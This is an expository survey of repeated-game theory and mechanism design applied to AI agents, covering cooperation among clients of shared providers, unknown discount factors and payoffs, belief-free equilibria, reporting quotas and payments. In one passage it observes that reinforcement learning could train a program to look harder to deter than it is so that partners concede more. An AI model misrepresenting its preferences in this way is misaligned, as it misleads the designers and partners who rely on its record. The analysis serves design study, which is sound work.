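In their Prisoner's Dilemma, two clients lose 2 each if both cooperate and 4 each if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator loses 5 and the defector loses nothing. One provider advises 90% of the clients in each role, and the other advises 10%. In the only equilibrium, even in a single round, the large provider tells all its clients to cooperate and the small one tells all its clients to defect. The large provider's clients mostly meet each other, and a pair of them loses 4 in total if both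 cooperate, 5 if only one does, and 8 if neither does. The small provider's clients mostly meet cooperators they can exploit, so they lose 0.4 on average, while the large provider's clients lose 2.3.

Cooperation here needs no discount factor, because the same provider advises both sides in most encounters. If each provider advises clients in only one role, such as when one advises all the buyers and the other all the sellers, this effect disappears and the equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game. Size isn't always a handicap, since Shaki and colleagues find that the larger provider's clients do better in a game where clients share a prize for choosing what the majority chooses.

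With the running example's payoffs and the same shares, the large provider's clients average 2.7 in a single round and the small provider's average 4.6. If the game is repeated, the large provider might try to make the small one cooperate, so that everyone gets 3. Grim trigger's usual threat is to return to the one-round equilibrium, but that wouldn't work because the small provider prefers that equilibrium to cooperation. The large provider has to threaten instead that its own clients will defect, which brings both averages down to 1.

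Suppose both providers tell their clients to defect for one round after any deviation and then to cooperate again, and the punishment restarts if either provider breaks it off. The threat deters the small provider when δ is at least 0.8. But the large provider could get 2.7 by cooperating during the punishment, so it will carry out the threat only if

(1 − δ) × 1 + δ × 3 ≥ 2.7, or δ ≥ 0.85.

Cooperation by everyone therefore requires more patience here than between two independent agents, who need a discount factor of only 1/2. The providers must have this patience, but their clients can be completely impatient.

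Shaki and colleagues prove a general folk theorem for providers. For any feasible payoffs above the providers' minmax payoffs, there are strategies that yield payoffs as close to these as desired, and no provider can gain more than a small amount ε by deviating from its strategy. The same strategies work for every discount factor δ above some threshold, so nobody has to know δ exactly.

The main difficulty in the proof is finding out who deviated. In one example, a planner, a burglar and a driver each accuse one of the other two of a robbery. Each of three providers advises 80% of the clients in one role and 10% in each of the others. If 1% too many burglars accuse the planner, any of the three providers could be responsible, so the other two wouldn't know whom to punish.

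The strategies solve this by inspecting one provider at a time:

1. The inspected provider usually gives the agreed advice, but at random moments, known only to itself, it makes a test move by telling all its clients in each role to take the same action.
2. The others know its share of the clients, so they know the largest change in behaviour that it could cause alone. If they see a larger change, someone else must have deviated too. They clear the inspected provider and move on to the next.
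3. If no change is too large but changes occur more often than the test moves should produce, the others punish the inspected provider for a fixed number of rounds.

A provider that often deviates while another is under inspection will eventually do so during a test move. This produces a change too large for the inspected provider to have caused, which clears that provider. The inspection then moves on until it reaches the deviator, which no such change can clear.

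The theory describes a possible future more than current practice. Shaki and colleagues note that developers typically optimize today's models for the individual user's response, not for the joint payoff of all users. Clients may also ignore the advice or switch providers, possibilities that the theory excludes.

### Cooperating with a partner that may be impatient

An agent that knows its own δ may not know its partner's. Suppose that, in the running example, Column is patient and plays grim trigger with probability p, and is otherwise impatient and always defects. Row must choose between grim trigger and permanent defection.

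If Column is impatient, cooperating costs Row 1 in the first round, because Row gets 0 instead of 1. Row then defects too, so nothing else changes. If Column is patient, cooperating costs Row 2 in the first round but earns it 2 more in every later round, which is worth 2δ/(1 − δ) in total. Row should therefore cooperate when

p × (2δ/(1 − δ) − 2) ≥ (1 − p) × 1,

which simplifies to

p ≥ (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1).

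| Row's δ | Lowest probability of a patient partner at which Row cooperates |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.06 |
| 0.99 | 0.005 |

A very patient agent can benefit from cooperating even with a partner that is probably impatient, since it risks only one bad round for the chance of many rounds of higher payoffs. An agent with δ = 0.5 has to be certain that its partner is patient. Row's exact δ therefore matters here, whereas in the original game it mattered only whether δ was above 1/2.

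Column has the same problem, however. It will cooperate only if it expects Row to cooperate, which depends on what Row believes about Column, and so on without end. Maor and Solan (2018), in *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors*, show that this infinite list of requirements reduces to three conditions. They consider agents who either play grim trigger or always defect, depending on what they know. Such strategies form an equilibrium exactly when:

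- every agent that cooperates has a δ high enough for grim trigger to deter it from defecting;
- every agent that cooperates thinks it sufficiently likely that the other will cooperate;
- every agent that defects thinks it sufficiently likely that the other will defect.

The second condition depends on the agent's own δ. An earlier thesis with the same title, by Maor (2010), gives a general formula for the required probability, which reduces to the one above with the running example's payoffs. The third condition is necessary because an agent too optimistic about its partner would rather cooperate than defect.

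These conditions can prevent cooperation even when most agents are patient enough for it. Suppose 40% of agents have δ = 0.6, 25% have δ = 0.55, and the remaining 35% are too impatient to cooperate with anyone. Each agent knows these shares but not its partner's δ. Agents with δ = 0.55 cooperate only if the probability that their partner will cooperate is at least 0.69. At most 65% of partners would, so these agents defect. Only the 40% with δ = 0.6 might still cooperate, but they need a probability of at least 0.5, so they defect too. Nobody cooperates, although 65% of the agents would have cooperated with a partner they knew to be patient. If the most patient group had δ = 0.7 instead, its members would need a probability of only 0.27, and they would still cooperate with each other.

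Other strategies may do better than grim trigger. Maor and Solan give an example in which grim trigger would support no cooperation, but agents signal for a short period and then cooperate. They also find that a small amount of uncertainty about δ does little harm in the Prisoner's Dilemma, under both definitions of "small" that they examine. In some other games, a small amount of uncertainty under one of these definitions can change the outcome much more.

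Maor's thesis also covers agents who don't know their own discount factor. In that case, conditions like those above are still sufficient for cooperation but no longer necessary. This seems relevant to language models, whose measured patience changes with the wording of the question.

The analysis so far covers only partners that are patient or always defect. A partner might instead cooperate whatever happens, as OpenAI's model did in the game with a 75% chance of ending. If Column is an unconditional cooperator with probability s and otherwise plays grim trigger, Row can earn 5 every round by always defecting against the unconditional cooperator. Row therefore cooperates only if δ(1 − s) ≥ 1/2. With δ = 0.9, Row defects once s exceeds about 0.44, so even a patient player defects if it doubts enough that its partner will punish it.

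### Equilibria that don't depend on the exact discount factor

A designer can look for strategies that work for any high enough δ instead of modelling beliefs about δ. Cavounidis and colleagues call a combination of strategies a Blackwell equilibrium if it remains an equilibrium for every discount factor above some bound. Grim trigger qualifies in the running example, with a bound of 1/2. Such equilibria also suit a group whose members differ in patience, since all sufficiently patient members will agree that the strategy is optimal.

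The requirement causes trouble mainly when agents have to randomize. An agent randomizes willingly only if it is indifferent between the actions. Suppose a punishment requires an agent to randomize between two actions, one of which earns it 1 less in the current round. To make it indifferent, the other agents have to raise its next-round payoff after that action by 1.11 if δ = 0.9, or by 1.05 if δ = 0.95. If they use the wrong δ, the agent strictly prefers one of the actions and stops randomizing.

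Under perfect monitoring, not knowing the discount factor changes little about which payoffs players can sustain. Cavounidis and colleagues prove a folk theorem for Blackwell equilibria in which the minmax payoff may be higher than usual, because punishers can randomize only between actions that give them the same payoff in the current round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the minmax payoff stays the same because the punishment is to defect, which requires no randomizing.

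When agents see noisy public signals, the requirement also rules out the slight gain from random defection in the two-signal Prisoner's Dilemma of the previous section. Cavounidis and colleagues show that without a public coin, in almost all games, agents in a Blackwell equilibrium can randomize only when they play an equilibrium of the stage game. They can still cooperate by using strategies that don't randomize.

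Uncertainty about δ limits cooperation far more when signals are private. If the agents' signals are independent of each other given the actions, an agent can't infer from its own signals whether its partner is about to punish or forgive. The partner will base that choice on its private signals only if it is indifferent between the two, which again requires an exact δ. Cavounidis and colleagues prove that in a class of games that includes the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only Blackwell equilibrium outcome is the stage-game equilibrium in every round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means permanent defection. Sugaya's folk theorem for private monitoring shows that patient agents can cooperate under similar conditions when δ is common knowledge. A designer who doesn't know the agents' δ precisely therefore has a strong reason to make signals public.

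Shaki and colleagues' strategies for providers also work for all high values of δ and use secretly timed test moves. They avoid the conflict because they only have to be approximately optimal. An inspected provider may gain slightly by skipping a test move, but the theorem allows gains below ε.

### When agents differ in patience

If agents have different discount factors and everyone knows them, grim trigger sustains cooperation when each agent's δ is above its own threshold. In the running example, the less patient agent must have a δ of at least 1/2.

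Maor and Solan report that Lehrer and Pauzner (1999) showed that when the agents in a two-agent game have different discount factors, the set of feasible payoffs is typically larger than the set of mixtures of stage-game payoffs. This is because the agents can trade over time. The impatient agent takes more in early rounds, when payoffs matter most to it, and the patient agent takes more later.

Suppose Row has δ = 0.9 and Column has δ = 0.7. In the first round, Row cooperates and Column defects. From then on, a public coin selects mutual cooperation three-quarters of the time and lets Row exploit Column the rest of the time. In these later rounds Row averages 3.5 and Column 2.25. Their average discounted payoffs are

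Row: 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 3.15,

Column: 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 2.25 = 3.075.

Both players get more than the 3 they would earn from steady mutual cooperation. They couldn't both do so if they had the same δ. The threat of permanent defection is enough to sustain this arrangement. It is hardest to sustain in rounds where Column has to cooperate with a cooperating partner, but even then Column expects an average of 2.475 if it complies and 2.2 if it defects.

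Such trades have limits, because an impatient agent that has already taken most of its share has little left to lose by defecting. If Column's δ were 0.6, it would defect in the first round of mutual cooperation.

Unequal patience also changes which outcomes are efficient. Steady mutual cooperation is efficient when both agents have the same δ, but here it leaves both worse off than they could be. So a designer that doesn't know the agents' discount factors may not be able to tell which outcomes are efficient, even if it knows every payoff in the table.

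## What if agents do not know one another's payoffs?

Maor and Solan note that a threat is only as effective as the loss it would inflict. That loss depends on what the target values. Suppose Row has the usual payoffs in the running example, but Column gets P from mutual defection instead of 1. The threat of permanent defection then deters Column when δ ≥ 2/(5 − P), by the grim-trigger formula.

| Column's payoff from mutual defection | Column's loss in each round of punishment | Lowest δ that deters Column |
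|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 3.2 | none (it gains 0.2) | none |

In the last row, Column prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation, so the threat of mutual defection can't deter it from defecting, however patient it is. No other threat would work either, since Column can secure 3.2 by always defecting, whatever Row does.

Row can choose the right punishment without knowing P, because defecting holds Column to its minmax payoff whatever P is. But Row can't predict whether the threat will work. Suppose Column's δ is 0.7, and Row assumes that P is 1 when it is really 2.5. The threat fails to deter Column, which defects in the first round, and Row then carries out the punishment.

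The theory depends heavily on who lacks the information. In some models each agent knows its own payoffs but not the others', and in others nobody knows the payoffs at first and everyone learns about them during play.

### When agents know only their own payoffs

An agent that knows its own payoffs could tell the others what would hurt it, but it may gain by lying. Suppose P is either 1 or 3.2, and only Column knows which. If P is 3.2, Column will cooperate only if it averages more than 3.2. Row could let Column exploit it in 11% of rounds, with both cooperating in the rest, so that Column averages 3.22 and Row 2.67. But a Column with P = 1 would also claim that P is 3.2, because it would then average 3.22 instead of the 3 it would get from steady cooperation.

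Row can remove this temptation by adding some mutual defection, which hurts a liar more than an honest claimant. Suppose a Column that claims P = 3.2 gets mutual cooperation in 80% of rounds, a chance to exploit Row in 10%, and mutual defection in 10%. It then averages 3.22 if the claim is true but only 3 if it is false, so it gains nothing by lying. To make the claim believable, Row accepts an average of 2.5 instead of 2.67 with a Column that really has P = 3.2. The arrangement is also fragile, because permanent defection would lower an honest claimant's average payoff by only 0.02 a round. That threat deters it from deviating only if its δ is at least 0.99.

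Economists call an agent's private information about its payoffs its type. In a completely revealing equilibrium, every agent reveals its type through its action in the first round, and all agents then follow a plan that depends on those types. *Bayesian Repeated Games and Reputation* (Forges and Salomon, 2014) proves that without discounting, every Nash equilibrium gives the same payoffs as some completely revealing one. The proof assumes that agents know their own payoffs, that types are independent, and that the same punishment is the harshest against every type, as defecting is in the running example.

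The argument starts from the fact that agents' beliefs about one another eventually settle. After that, learning the others' types would give an agent no reason to change its behaviour, because its payoff depends only on its own type and everyone's actions. The agents might as well reveal their types in the first round, because without discounting, no finite number of early rounds affects the average payoff.

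A liar in such an equilibrium can also decide, after seeing the other agents' types, whether to follow the plan for its pretended type or abandon the plan and accept punishment. Forges and Salomon illustrate this with two agents that each have a favourite action. A normal agent gets 3 if both choose its favourite, 1 if both choose the other's favourite, and 0 if their choices differ. A stubborn agent gets 3 whenever it chooses its own favourite. Under the plan, two normal agents coordinate on each agent's favourite half the time, a normal agent and a stubborn one both choose the stubborn agent's favourite, and two stubborn agents each choose their own.

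A normal agent that poses as stubborn gets 3 instead of 2 from a normal partner, but 0 instead of 1 from a stubborn one. If it had to follow the plan even with a stubborn partner, it would be honest as long as the probability of a normal partner was at most 1/2. In the repeated game, a liar that meets a stubborn partner can abandon the plan and secure 3/4 instead of 0. Honesty is then worthwhile only if the probability of a normal partner is at most 1/5.

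### A game in which agents pose as greedy

In games without discounting, the incentive to lie can be so strong that no equilibrium exists. In Forges and Salomon's main example, two agents each have one unit of a private good in every round, which they can keep or contribute. One contribution is enough to produce a public good worth 1 to each agent. For example, one of two colleagues might have to attend a committee on behalf of both.

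Suppose that keeping the unit is worth 0.5 to a normal agent and 10 to a greedy one. Row is normal with probability 0.9 and Column with probability 0.5. A greedy agent can guarantee itself 10 per round by never contributing. If it contributed in more than a tenth of rounds, it would average less than 10 even if its partner contributed in all the other rounds. A normal partner therefore has to do nearly all the contributing. As a result, a normal agent that poses as greedy averages at least 1.36 when its partner is normal.

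The average payoffs of two honest normal agents add up to at most 2.5, so at least one of them gets 1.25 or less. That agent would do better to pose as greedy. If its partner turns out to be greedy, it can start contributing and will have lost at most 0.05 by pretending. So there is no completely revealing equilibrium and, by Forges and Salomon's theorem, no equilibrium at all. The same is true when each agent has only a tiny probability of being greedy, provided that greedy agents value their private good highly enough.

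With discounting, an equilibrium always exists. Forges and Salomon construct equilibria that work like wars of attrition, in which normal agents refuse to contribute until one gives in and makes most or all of the later contributions. Without discounting, these would not be equilibria, because an agent would lose nothing by waiting for the other to give in. With discounting, a normal agent loses 0.5 in each round without a contribution and can never fully recover it.

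In the simplest of these equilibria, greedy agents never contribute. As δ approaches 1, a normal Row averages 1 and a normal Column averages 1.4. Column does better because it is more likely to be greedy, so Row has less reason to expect it to give in. Column expects Row to give in at the start with probability 0.8. Theorists often use games without discounting as a simplified model of very patient agents, but without discounting this example has no equilibrium.

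### Equilibria that hold whatever agents believe

The war of attrition depends on the probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, which both agents have to know. *Belief-Free Equilibria in Games with Incomplete Information* (Hörner and Lovo, 2009) studies equilibria that do not depend on such probabilities. In a belief-free equilibrium, each agent's strategy is optimal after every history whatever it believes about the other's type, so the agents need not agree on any probabilities or revise them correctly.

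Hörner and Lovo's first example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which only one agent knows which action is cooperation and which is defection. Suppose that Row knows and Column doesn't, with the payoffs of the running example. Column can't tell which action would punish Row. If Column picks between the two actions with equal probability each round, Row can average 3 by defecting, which is as much as it gets from mutual cooperation.

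Column can do better by adjusting to Row's past actions. A theorem by David Blackwell implies that, over a long punishment, Column can hold Row to an average of about 2.25 whichever action is defection. An informed Column could hold Row to 1, but 2.25 is low enough to deter a patient Row. Row can therefore show Column which action is cooperative by playing it, and Column can copy Row. Misleading Column would only lead to mutual defection. Patient agents can each average close to 3, whatever Column believed at the start.

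In general, the payoffs of a belief-free equilibrium must satisfy two conditions. No agent can secure more by ignoring the arrangement, and no agent can gain by imitating another type, even if it knows the other agent's type. Hörner and Lovo prove that these conditions are almost sufficient for patient agents. In their construction, agents report their types in every round. An agent that thinks its partner has just lied still expects the truth next time, so it loses less by following the false report for one round than it would from a long punishment. An agent that changes its report receives a slightly lower payoff afterwards.

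Sometimes no payoffs meet both conditions. The public-good game has no belief-free equilibrium, because the strategies would have to remain an equilibrium whatever the agents believed. There may also be none when one agent's payoffs depend on what the other knows. In another of Hörner and Lovo's examples, the informed agent can get at most 2.8 in any arrangement that its partner would accept in both states, but it can guarantee itself at least 3 in one of those states by ignoring its information and randomizing. Hörner and Lovo do find belief-free equilibria in most auctions and in standard models of firms that compete on price or quantity.

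Pęski (2014), in *Repeated games with incomplete information and discounting*, considers agents who know their own payoffs and discount the future equally. If the game has a sufficiently rich set of belief-free equilibria, patient agents can approximate every equilibrium payoff while revealing information in only finitely many rounds, possibly separated by long periods in which all types behave alike. This makes it possible to compute the set of equilibrium payoffs. An earlier paper, *Repeated games with incomplete information on one side* (2008), did the same for one informed agent with two possible types.

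Pęski finds that discounting typically allows more equilibrium payoffs than no discounting, because what agents earn before they reveal their types then counts. Cripps and Thomas (2003), in *Some Asymptotic Results in Discounted Repeated Games of One-Sided Incomplete Information*, study games where only one agent's payoffs are uncertain. If both agents have the same discount factor and the available payoffs meet a certain condition, a result much like the folk theorem still holds when the uncertainty is small. But if the informed agent is far more patient than the other, its payoffs are essentially those of the game without discounting, and a little uncertainty can abruptly change which payoffs are possible.

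### When nobody knows the payoffs

Suppose instead that mutual defection gives both agents a payoff of either 1 or 3.2, and neither knows which. They have no private information to lie about, but they have to learn the payoff by experimenting. If it is 1, they should cooperate, and if it is 3.2, they should both defect. Suppose also that payoffs are noisy, so the agents need ten rounds of mutual defection to be reasonably sure. If the payoff is 1, they average 2.81 over the whole game when δ = 0.99 and 2.98 when δ = 0.999, so more patient agents lose less by experimenting.

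Wiseman (2005), in *A Partial Folk Theorem for Games with Unknown Payoff Distributions*, compares learning unknown payoffs to a gambler finding out which of several slot machines pays best. He assumes that agents observe all actions and that information about the true payoffs is public. For any choice of feasible and individually rational payoffs for each possible state, agents who are patient enough have an equilibrium in which they experiment, learn the state, and come close to the payoffs chosen for it.

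When monitoring is noisy, agents may also not know what the signals mean. A low market price may mean that a rival has produced too much or that demand is weak. Fudenberg and Yamamoto address this with equilibria in which agents respond to public signals and no agent would gain by deviating, whatever the true payoffs and meaning of the signals are. If the signals are informative enough, the agents can get approximately the payoffs they could have got if they had known both from the start.

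The punishments in these equilibria depend on the state. After a low price, firms can switch to a plan that lowers the suspect's profit only if demand is strong, because a low price is evidence of cheating when demand is strong but proves little when it is weak. The firms can choose this plan before they know how strong demand is.

### Learning the same thing together

Coordination is harder when each agent learns from signals that only it can see. Sugaya and Yamamoto describe two firms that enter a new market and see each other's prices, but only their own sales. A high price is profitable only if the market is good and the other firm also charges a high price. A firm with strong sales may still charge a low price because it doesn't know whether its rival also thinks the market is good. A firm may also charge a high price in a bad market to mislead its rival.

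To coordinate reliably, the firms need common learning. Each must become almost certain of the state, almost certain that the other is almost certain, and so on. Sugaya and Yamamoto show that patient agents can achieve this in equilibrium if they communicate what they have learned through their actions. The version with two agents and two states divides the game into blocks:

1. Each agent in turn spends T rounds collecting signals, while both play actions that make the signals informative. It then decides which state is more likely.
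2. The agents report their conclusions through their actions in a single round.
3. For T² rounds, they play actions that suit the reported state. These actions also carry out each agent's plan to reward or punish the other in that state.
4. For another 4T rounds, they report the signals they saw while learning, which they use for small corrections to the next block's plans.

If T = 100, a block lasts 10,601 rounds, and the main phase takes up 94% of them. Agents restart their learning in each block, so a wrong conclusion affects only that block.

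This procedure needs signals with two properties. First, some combination of actions must let every agent tell the states apart, even if another agent changes its action. The example with an unknown payoff from mutual defection fails this requirement if agents learn only from their own payoffs. When Row cooperates instead of defecting, Column gets 5 in either state and learns nothing about the state. Sugaya and Yamamoto note that an agent that can block the others' learning may secure a payoff well above its minmax.

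Second, the agents' signals must be correlated, so that each can check the other's reports. For each possible state, Column compares Row's report with what its own signals would lead it to expect in that state. If the two don't fit, Column becomes more likely to choose a plan that punishes Row only in that state. A slight correlation is enough if the agents collect signals for long enough. By contrast, *A partial folk theorem for games with private learning* (Wiseman 2012) relies on signals that are almost public, according to Sugaya and Yamamoto. Both properties hold for almost all signal structures, but they can fail when agents draw on entirely separate sources of information.

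Agents can also learn privately without sharing what they find. Yamamoto (2012), in *Individual Learning and Cooperation in Noisy Repeated Games*, constructs equilibria in which two agents eventually do as well as they would in a belief-free equilibrium if they knew the state. Neither agent has to guess what the other has learned, but Sugaya and Yamamoto point out that these equilibria are generally inefficient because the agents don't coordinate.

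### What agents still have to know

None of these results lets agents start from complete ignorance:

| Result | What agents may not know | What they still have to know |
|---|---|---|
| Forges and Salomon | Other agents' types | Their own payoffs, the possible types and their probabilities |
| Hörner and Lovo | Other agents' types and the probabilities of types | The possible states and which of them each agent can tell apart |
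| Pęski | Other agents' types | Their own payoffs, the possible types and which of them have a positive probability |
| Wiseman | The state | The possible states and the payoffs in each |
| Fudenberg and Yamamoto | The state, including how signals depend on actions | The possible combinations of payoffs and signal structure |
| Sugaya and Yamamoto | The state | The possible states and the probabilities of signals in each |

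For trained agents, the signal structure is probably the easiest of these to establish, because an engineer who builds the channel between two programs can measure how often it loses messages or falsely reports a defection. The probabilities of types are much harder to justify, because nobody has a reliable record of how often a given kind of training produces a given goal. This favours Hörner and Lovo's approach, which doesn't need those probabilities.

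But every result requires a list of possible payoffs that includes the true ones, and observed behaviour is a poor basis for such a list. Suppose an engineer sees Column always defect against a partner that plays grim trigger. Column might have P = 1 and δ = 0.45, or P = 2.5 and δ = 0.75, or P = 3.2 and any δ. Raising the chance of another round could lead Column to cooperate in the first two cases but not in the third. The engineer could learn more by varying the payoffs and the length of the game, but would still have to guess how Column behaves in untested situations.

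If an engineer lists more possible types, the list is more likely to include the agents' true types, but a belief-free equilibrium is less likely to exist. Such an equilibrium has to work for every type on the list, including types that almost certainly don't occur. In the public-good game, adding a greedy type for each agent was enough to eliminate all belief-free equilibria.

Inferring goals from behaviour also recreates the incentive to lie. If others use an agent's record in place of a stated report of its payoffs, the agent gets better terms by seeming hard to hurt. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because ordinary reinforcement learning could train a program to ignore punishment if its partners concede more whenever it does so. Unless a designer makes honest behaviour worthwhile, a program's record may make it look harder to deter than it is.

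The theorems also assume that payoffs stay fixed, but developers retrain and replace agents. An update could change an agent's goals just after its partners had worked them out. The agents in these models also learn about payoffs while playing equilibrium strategies, so they do not have to work out what strategy their partner is following.

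## Can a designer reach efficient outcomes without knowing the agents' preferences?

Lee and Sabourian's regimes rely on agents who know one another's preferences and can expose a lie. If each agent knows only its own preferences, the designer needs another way to make honesty worthwhile, such as limiting how often an agent can make a given report or charging for it. If the agents are learning programs, the designer can also skip reports and infer preferences from how the programs respond to payments.

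### Limiting the number of strong reports

Suppose two programs, Row and Column, both request a processor in every round. A controller answers yes or no to Row, and Column gets the processor if the answer is no. The processor is worth 3 to a program with a strong need and 1 to a program with a weak need. Each program's need is strong or weak with equal probability in each round, independently of the other's need and of earlier rounds. Only the program itself can observe its need.

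The controller is meant to give the processor to the program with the stronger need and to flip a coin if the needs are equal. With honest reports, each program would average 1.25. But if the other program is honest, a program with a weak need gets the processor a quarter of the time by reporting honestly and three-quarters of the time by claiming a strong need. Both programs therefore always claim a strong need, the controller always flips a coin, and each program averages only 1.

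*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) solves this kind of problem by requiring agents to report each preference as often as it is expected to occur. Here, each program must report a strong need in exactly 10 of 20 rounds. A program that falsely reports a strong need gains 0.5 on average, but it then has one fewer strong report to use when its need is strong. Reporting a weak need in that round loses it 1.5, so lying leaves it worse off.

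The same reasoning applies to any efficient goal if the agents' preferences are independent and each agent cares only about its own. Suppose Row could gain by rearranging its reports without changing how often it makes each one. Column would be no worse off, because Column's payoff depends on how often Row reports a strong preference, not on whether the reports are true. Row would then gain without hurting Column, so the original goal can't have been efficient.

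A quota forces some false reports, because a program's need won't be strong in exactly half the rounds. The expected share of these false reports is about 9% with 20 rounds, 4% with 100 and 0.4% with 10,000. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) “Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions”* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrected a bound in the original paper but confirmed that the share approaches zero as the number of decisions grows. For two agents who bargain over many identical goods, *A note on linked bargaining* gives a slightly richer mechanism whose losses shrink exponentially.

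*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* shows that quotas also come close to full implementation, meaning that the payoffs in every equilibrium approach the target payoffs as the number of decisions grows. In the example, Column can report a strong need in only half the rounds, and it doesn't know when Row's need is strong. Row can therefore secure about 1.25 by being as honest as its quota allows, and Column can do the same. Their average payoffs can't add up to more than 2.5, so neither can get much more than 1.25.

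If the programs report on all the rounds at once, their patience doesn't matter. If the rounds arrive one at a time, a false strong report gains 0.5 now and costs 1.5 perhaps k rounds later, so it doesn't pay as long as

1.5δᵏ ≥ 0.5, or δᵏ ≥ 1/3.

With δ = 0.99, this holds for delays of up to 109 rounds, so a quota over 100 rounds works well. With δ = 0.9, it holds only for delays of up to 10 rounds. A program this impatient would use up its strong reports early in a long block, so the controller would need blocks of about 10 rounds, in which quotas force about 12% of reports to be false.

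The controller doesn't have to know how strong a program's need is in any particular round, but it must know how often each level of need occurs. If a program's need is strong in only a quarter of rounds, a quota of one-half forces it to lie in about a quarter of them. Some goals are also unachievable. Doval and Smolin (2026) note in *Calibrated Mechanism Design* that research on linked decisions and on very patient agents has identified the same requirement, cyclical monotonicity. This means that an agent can't gain from any lie that leaves the frequencies of its reports unchanged. If the controller wanted to favour the program with the weaker need, for example, both programs would swap the two reports, and no quota would reveal it.

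### Paying each agent for its effect on the others

If the programs can pay each other, the controller doesn't need a quota. An honest Column gets 0.75 on average when Row reports a strong need and 1.75 when Row reports a weak one, so a strong report lowers Column's average by 1. Suppose Row pays Column 0.5 whenever Row reports a strong need and receives 0.5 from Column whenever Row reports a weak one. The same payments apply to Column's reports, with the roles reversed.

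A strong report now costs a program 1 more than a weak one and raises its chance of getting the processor by one-half. The higher chance is worth 1.5 if its need is strong and 0.5 if it is weak, so a program does better by reporting truthfully in both cases. The payments between the programs always cancel out, so the controller spends nothing.

This becomes harder when preferences persist. If Column's need today helps predict its need tomorrow, the expected effect of Row's reports on Column's payoff depends on what Column has reported. Column could then lie to change the payments it exchanges with Row. Susan Athey and Ilya Segal solved this problem in *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism* (2013). In each round, an agent receives a payment equal to the change its latest report makes to the others' expected discounted payoffs. If the agent is honest, these changes average zero whatever the others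 have reported, because upward and downward revisions to a good forecast cancel on average. Column therefore can't influence the average amount it will pay Row, so the designer can have Column make the payment without giving it a reason to lie.

The mechanism assumes that payments simply add to an agent's payoff, that each agent's payoff depends only on its own information, and that this information is independent of the others'. The designer must also know the probabilities of different preferences and, if preferences persist, the discount factor. Athey and Segal show that sufficiently patient agents can enforce the mechanism themselves if their preferences keep changing in a suitably regular way. They prove that honesty is an equilibrium, but not that it is the only one.

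### What is lost without payments

Lee and Sabourian extended their work on repeated implementation to agents with private information. They showed that, under minor conditions, a designer can guarantee the target payoffs in every equilibrium if the social choice function is efficient and incentive compatible. A function is incentive compatible if honest reporting is an equilibrium when agents meet only once.

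The rule for the processor is efficient, but without payments it isn't incentive compatible, because a program with a weak need gains by lying. Lee and Sabourian can drop the incentive compatibility requirement for patient agents in some cases where one agent's information affects another's payoff, because the other agent can then detect a lie from what it earns. That doesn't help here, because Column never finds out how much Row needed the processor.

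Without payments, the controller can reward honesty only through what happens in later rounds, so the result depends on how patient the programs are. Programs with δ = 0 can't do better than the coin flip, which averages 1, but very patient programs can come close to 1.25. With payments, programs can get exactly 1.25 at any discount factor.

### A mechanism for agents that follow their regrets

The agents so far could work out that honesty is in their interest, but a learning program might only adjust its behaviour in response to past payoffs. A no-regret learner's average payoff ends up no worse than that of the best fixed action against the play it faced. One way to achieve this is regret matching, in which a program calculates how much more each message would have earned in the past, holding the others' messages fixed, and then chooses messages with probabilities proportional to these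 regrets. If one message would have earned 0.3 more per round and another 0.1 more, it sends the first with probability 3/4.

Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2000 that play under a version of regret matching approaches the set of correlated equilibria, in which agents act on related private information. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so a designer who wants regret matching to lead to the right outcome may have to consider more equilibria than just the Nash equilibria.

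*Correlated equilibrium implementation* (Banerjee, Chen and Sun, 2025) shows that the stricter requirement, that every correlated equilibrium give the right outcome, doesn't reduce what a designer can achieve. A designer who can use payments and lotteries can meet it exactly when the social choice function is Maskin monotonic. Learners that approach any of these equilibria will then produce the right outcome almost all the time.

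In their mechanism, each agent reports the state twice. The designer picks two agents at random and uses the second report of one to select an outcome and the first report of the other to check it. If the checker's reported preferences show that it prefers a prearranged alternative, the designer mostly carries out that alternative. The designer also fines the agent whose report failed the check, and the fine is larger than any agent's possible gain from changing the outcome. Lotteries tailored to each type of agent give checkers a strict reason to report their preferences honestly. The designer imposes smaller penalties on agents whose two reports conflict. In equilibrium, nobody pays a fine, and the mechanism doesn't need an integer game.

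Banerjee and colleagues simulated a buyer and a seller. The good is worth 12 or 20 to the buyer and costs the seller 2 or 8. In the simulated state, the value is 12 and the cost is 8, and the designer wants them to trade at 10. If both claimed that the cost was 2, the price would be 6 and the seller would lose 2. The seller can instead choose to sell half a unit for 3 and lose only 1. A seller whose cost really was 2 would not choose this, because it would earn 2 instead of 4.

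The learners started by choosing messages at random and settled on honest reports after about 200 rounds. With the same learning rule, an earlier mechanism designed for Nash equilibrium typically took 2,500 rounds or more, and a third mechanism took about 5,000. Both slower mechanisms also led to larger payments during learning.

These results are encouraging but cover only one of the four possible states, and the designer's goal is not Maskin monotonic in all of them. Suppose the value is really 20 and the cost is 2, where the designer also wants a price of 10. If both agents claim that the value is 12, the price is 6. As in Mezzetti and Renou's example of a seller and a buyer, any alternative that would make either agent expose the lie would also tempt that agent to object to an honest report. By Banerjee and colleagues' own theorem, no mechanism can guarantee the designer's goal in every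 state.

The simulated learning rule is also simpler than the one in Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem. For each message, Hart and Mas-Colell's rule compares past play with what would have happened if the program had replaced that message with another. The formula in the paper compares past play only with always sending one message, which in general guarantees only a weaker kind of equilibrium.

### A designer that doesn't know what the agent believes

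A designer may know what an agent wants without knowing what the agent believes. The usual models assume a common prior, so everyone starts with the same probabilities. *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* (Camara, Hartline and Johnsen, 2020) replaces this assumption with learning from experience.

In their example, a drug company designs a trial for each new drug, and a regulator decides whether to approve it. The company wants every drug approved, while the regulator wants to approve only good ones. If both know that a third of drugs are good, a fully informative trial leads to approval in a third of cases. The company can double the approval rate with a trial that recommends all the good drugs and half the bad ones. A recommended drug is then equally likely to be good or bad, so the regulator might as well approve it.

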